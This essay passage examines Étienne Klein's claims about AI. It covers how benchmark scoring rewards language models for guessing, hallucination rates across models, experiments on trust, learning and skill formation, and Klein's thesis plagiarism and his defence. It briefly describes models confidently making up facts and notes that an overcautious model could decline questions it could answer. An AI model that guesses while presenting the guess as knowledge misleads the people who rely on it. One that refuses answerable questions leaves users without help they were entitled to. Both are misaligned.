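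Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of "Canberra" can expect 0.6 points if it answers and none if it abstains. Even when the model is only 1% sure, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, as on a multiple-choice exam without negative marking.

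They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75 a mistake costs three points, so the model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. With a threshold of 0.5 it should answer.

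This only works if something inside the model tracks how much information it has. Lindsey and colleagues found such signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declined to answer questions about people, and features for familiar names switched that default off. When the researchers activated those features for an invented person, the model made up facts about him. Some hallucinations seem to arise in the same way, when a name is familiar but the model has little information about the person. "Indifferent to truth" is therefore too strong for at least this model, because it roughly tracked how much information it had, though this tracking sometimes failed.

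### How often do models guess?

Leading models hallucinate at very different rates, which we would not expect if hallucination followed simply from writing plausible text. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm put the figure at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

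The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, but it isn't the share of all answers that are false. It leaves out every question that the model got right. Ignoring partly correct answers, it is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined).

In an invented example, one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, so 5.9% of its responses are false. A second model answers only 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so 2.4% of its responses are false, but it declines more than half of the questions. About 6% of the answers each model gives are false. A low guessing rate means that a model usually declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. It doesn't mean that the model can answer many questions correctly, and an overcautious model could get a low rate by declining questions it might have got right.

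All four systems are language models that write token by token, so that can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. The difference must come from how the companies built and trained them, although we can't tell from the figures which choices mattered. An earlier comparison by OpenAI, published alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, suggests that willingness to abstain matters. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong, so abstaining cut errors by about two-thirds and lowered accuracy by two points.

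Klein's worry about plausible text is justified for models that guess at least half the time when they don't know the answer. It doesn't necessarily apply to generative AI in general, because developers can do a lot to change how often a model guesses.

### Can readers spot the false answers?

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with answers and explanations from language models, including GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good support for Klein, since people were persuaded by the amount of fluent text rather than its quality. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people judged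 the answers' accuracy better.

That experiment had no human-written text for comparison, but *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) included some. The study asked 697 people to judge tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, some written by real users and some by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Participants recognised 89% of GPT-3's false tweets, slightly less than the 92% they recognised of those written by people. But they recognised 84% of GPT-3's true tweets as true, against 72% of the human ones.

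Fluent text can also help people believe what is true, and it may even undo false beliefs. Curien and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model argued against conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

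## What does Klein say AI changes in judgment, learning and authorship?

Klein wants a public debate about which decisions people should hand over to AI, but he proposes no rule for choosing them. He says even less about how AI affects learning. His fullest argument is about authorship, in his June 2026 statement defending his doctoral thesis. He has a point about the present, but it doesn't excuse what he did in 1999.

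### Which decisions should people hand over to AI?

In his 2024 interview with Orange, Klein asked which decisions we should agree to delegate to AI and described AI as a full-scale test of humanity's collective intelligence. Orange reports no concrete rule from him on which decisions people should keep or who should run the debate he wants.

Such rules exist. Since 1978, French law has barred courts from judging a person's behaviour based on an automated personality profile. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right to refuse fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with some exceptions. Both rules apply according to what is at stake for the person. Klein could have said whether he found that test good enough, or where he would extend it.

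Rules like these don't cover most of what people delegate to ChatGPT. Someone asks it whether a mole looks dangerous or how to answer a landlord's letter, and follows the advice. A parliament can decide what courts and hospitals may do, but it can hardly regulate these private habits. Such habits depend on what people know about the tool, which may be why Klein gives so much weight to understanding technology.

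### Innovation, progress and purpose

About four minutes of the 20-minute video are about why innovation should not be confused with progress. An innovation is something new that people adopt. It counts as progress only if it makes life better, so someone has to define "better".

Klein had already drawn this distinction in *Sauvons le progrès* ("Let's save progress", 2017), a book of conversations with the journalist Denis Lafay. He argued that people who believed in progress accepted sacrifices for a future they could picture and wanted, while calls for innovation tend to rest on the fear that things will get worse if we don't innovate.

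The distinction between innovation and progress is useful for thinking about ChatGPT. A company that adopts ChatGPT because its competitors have is certainly innovating, but to know whether this is progress, we have to check, for example, whether its customers get better answers. We can't use the distinction to decide what to do when customers gain and employees lose. Klein leaves that to democratic debate, which is reasonable, but it means the distinction alone can't settle many disputes about AI.

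The longest chapter of the video, at just over seven minutes, is about understanding science and technology to give them a purpose. The idea is that people who don't understand a technology will let those who make and sell it decide its aims. But even specialists can't explain most of what happens inside a large language model, so full understanding can't be a condition for having a say. To decide whether a hospital should use AI to sort emergency patients, citizens mostly need to know how often it makes mistakes, which patients are harmed by them and who is responsible for them, all of which they can learn without mathematics.

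### What AI does to learning

Klein has left little on record about AI in schools. The Orange interview comes closest to the subject in its chapter on understanding technology, but Orange reports nothing there about teachers, homework or exams. AgoraVox accompanies the video "À l'ère de l'IA, comment penser ?" with only a short biography of Klein, and the title, which asks how we should think, doesn't show what he recommends. His general position is that citizens need scientific knowledge and a critical mind to tell true from false. A worry about students letting ChatGPT think for them would fit that position, but we can't attribute a specific claim about it to him.

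In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested that worry in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice stage. Some students had only their books and notes, while others also had either GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor.

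Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but they had different instructions. GPT Base simply helped with the problem, so students could ask for the answer and copy it. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as them. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 30 points out of 100 at both stages (an invented figure), GPT Base students would get about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and GPT Tutor students about 68 and 30.

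The students who used GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less. People's own experience of AI can mislead them, which matters for Klein's hope that they will judge it for themselves. The students who used GPT Tutor did far better in practice, but no better in the exam than those who used books and notes.

We can't tell from the experiment exactly why GPT Tutor avoided the harm. It withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base got only about half of the problems right. Models in 2026 rarely fail at school mathematics, so a student who copies from one would probably get better practice scores and might have even less reason to work through the problems.

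A newer experiment found a similar pattern among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant for explanations generally did better than those who let it write the code. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two groups, because participants chose how to use the assistant and the more motivated ones may have asked more questions.

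Both experiments measured learning over a very short time, so they can't show how years of using AI affect a person's judgment. But on Klein's question about delegation, they suggest that students, at least, shouldn't hand over the step they are trying to learn.

### The thesis and its withdrawal

Klein's argument about authorship came out of a scandal over his own writing. Guémart (2024) reported in *Étienne Klein, une thèse constellée de plagiats* that Klein's 1999 thesis on the unity of physics contained dozens of paragraphs, including whole pages, copied from about twenty authors without quotation marks or attribution. Guémart and Jean Abbiateci, his colleague at Arrêt sur images, typed sentences that didn't sound like Klein into Google Books, then checked the printed books in libraries. According to 陈, they found copied passages on 88 of the 429 pages, or about 20%.

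Arrêt sur images also published *Les copiés-collés d'Étienne Klein dans sa thèse* (2024), which lists passages from the thesis beside their sources. It starts with the opening of the thesis, where Klein used sentences from Albert Camus's *Le Mythe de Sisyphe* and from two books on the philosophy of science.

Université Paris Cité opened an inquiry that autumn and withdrew the doctorate in June 2026, after a procedure of about 20 months. It has not published its report, so the figures for the extent of the copying come from the press. Arrêt sur images and the newspaper *Le Monde* each cited unnamed sources who said that about two-thirds of the pages contained plagiarism. That count includes any page with a single borrowed sentence, so it doesn't measure how much of the text Klein copied. CNEWS's *Le physicien Étienne Klein déchu de son titre de docteur* (2026) opened with the much stronger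 claim that two-thirds of the pages "were" copy-and-paste.

Losing his doctorate undermined the rest of Klein's academic standing. The doctorate had allowed him to obtain the French qualification for supervising research. 陈 describes that qualification as a precondition for the rank of research director, which the CEA later took away from him. Times Higher Education reported that Radio France, the parent company of France Culture, dropped his programme, citing "recent developments".

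### How Klein defended himself

Klein published his statement the day after the news broke. In it, he took full responsibility for what he called "borrowings" and said he had been convinced he was working in the right way. 陈 notes that he never used the word "plagiarism" or mentioned losing his doctorate.

Klein began by saying that in 36 years as an author he had read a great deal of science, philosophy, literature and history. When he came across something true and well put, he sometimes absorbed it and used it later, not always consciously. He considers such sentences "shared knowledge before being the property of their authors".

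Klein had used a similar argument in 2016, when the magazine *L'Express* reported copying in his popular books. He said that nobody uses quotation marks or cites Copernicus to write that the Earth goes round the Sun. The physicist Gilles Cohen-Tannoudji, whose writing Klein had drawn on, partly agreed. Cohen-Tannoudji said that Klein had not needed to cite him in a press column about free kicks in football, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Long Overdue Downfall of Étienne Klein*.

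Klein is right that facts belong to everyone, and anyone can state in their own words that the Earth goes round the Sun. But Camus's sentences about the human longing for unity are his own writing and express his own thought. If Klein copied them because they were so well put, that is a reason to credit Camus. Unconscious memory also can't easily explain the longest passages. 陈 reports that Klein reproduced five pages of a translated article by the American physicist Gerald Holton and gave a source for only one fragment.

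Klein then said that the members of his jury had all read the thesis, questioned him for more than six hours and awarded the doctorate with their congratulations. The thesis included sentences by some of them, yet none objected during the defence or in their reports. Lambros Couloubaritsis, one of the three jury members he had copied, has since more or less taken his side. He told the journalists that people who teach and hold seminars together don't always realise what they borrow, and he spoke of an academic lineage.

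A jury can only accept copying it notices, though. Klein sometimes cited an author correctly and then, some pages later, copied more from the same author without a reference. A reader could easily assume the earlier citation covered both passages. Checking was also much harder in 1999. Google was a year old, and the plagiarism-detection service Turnitin did not launch until the following year, as Plagiarism Today points out. Even if the jury had noticed everything, it could not have given permission on behalf of the other authors. Klein copied pages of a translated article by the Dutch physicist Jan Willem van Holten, who said he had never authorised the copying and called it plagiarism. The philosopher of science Stéphanie Ruphy told Times Higher Education that a jury must not relax its standards because of professional or personal ties with a candidate.

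Klein also said that he changed his practice after 2016 and that his books are now full of quotation marks. He may well use more quotation marks than before, but he did not stop copying. The journalists have since reported dozens more copied passages in his books, talks and articles from 1991 to 2025, the most recent in a book from Gallimard.

Finally, he attacked the people checking his work as "zealots of quotation marks". He asked why they don't pursue scientific errors, lies and fake papers written by AI as energetically as they pursue missing quotation marks in decades-old texts. Those problems are serious, but they don't make the thesis any better. Attribution also helps people deal with them, because readers can check a statement when they know its source.

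Olivier Sartenaer, a philosopher of science at the University of Namur in Belgium, told the journal *Science* that such fallacious arguments send a terrible message to students and researchers. According to 李 and 王, he also said that publishers and media who kept working with Klein after 2016 gave a strong impression of cronyism, or at least of leniency. He called the university's decision courageous and thought it might strengthen public trust in academic institutions. His first criticism seems fair, because a student who believed the statement would conclude that copying is acceptable as long as the sentences are good and the examiners stay silent.

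### Does ChatGPT change what Klein owed his sources?

Klein extended his defence to ChatGPT. According to 李 and 王's summary, he argued that generative AI is rewriting and recombining human texts on a massive scale, which complicates the boundaries of "author", "originality" and "citation".

This is a reasonable description of the present. Thierry Poibeau, a French specialist in language and computing, also thinks that language models force us to ask again what we mean by an author. In *Les mots sans les choses* (2026), he discusses this alongside older questions about meaning and intention. When ChatGPT explains inertia, its wording usually reflects patterns from a huge number of texts, and nobody can name the page it came from. Citation rules assume that a writer can identify a source, so they don't fit this case well.

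But they fit Klein's thesis. He copied specific passages from specific books. He could have cited those books in a footnote in 1999, and two journalists were able to find the original passages 25 years later.

His obligations to his sources also depend on the rules at the time of his thesis defence, 23 years before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2025 he argued in a post, which he deleted within hours, that academic custom in the 1990s tolerated or even encouraged this kind of borrowing. But he had already contradicted that argument. In a 2014 radio interview about his thesis, he said that a doctoral student has to check whether anyone has already said the same thing and, if so, cite them. And in 2024, after the first revelations, he wrote that he knew he had broken "certain rules" and apologised, as CNEWS reported.

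Klein might mean, more generally, that attribution may matter less than his critics think, now that millions of people use text a machine has assembled from other people's work. But many writers object, and some have taken AI companies to court. Even if nobody objected, a thesis would be a special case, because it is also an exam. Citations show the examiners which parts are the candidate's own work, and the university awards the degree for those parts. A candidate who presents someone else's analysis as his own misleads the examiners, whether the analysis came from Camus, a willing friend or ChatGPT.

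The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Klein's view that AI merely imitates intelligence. He says he absorbs good sentences from his reading and later reproduces them, sometimes without realising it, which is close to what critics accuse language models of doing. If this kind of recombination isn't thinking when ChatGPT does it, it is a weak defence of a work of philosophy.

Research institutions haven't relaxed their rules because of AI. At the University of Strasbourg's AI day in July 2026, the librarian Adeline Rege discussed whether a chatbot can be an author (Rege (2026), in *ChatGPT peut-il être l'auteur d'un article scientifique ?*). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, had ruled this out in 2023 because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a paper. It also asks human authors to make sure their papers contain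 no plagiarism, including in AI-generated text.

AI makes such rules harder to enforce. The journalists caught Klein because he had copied word for word, so a search engine could match his sentences with the originals. A candidate who asked ChatGPT to reword Camus would still need to credit him, but a search would find no identical sentences.
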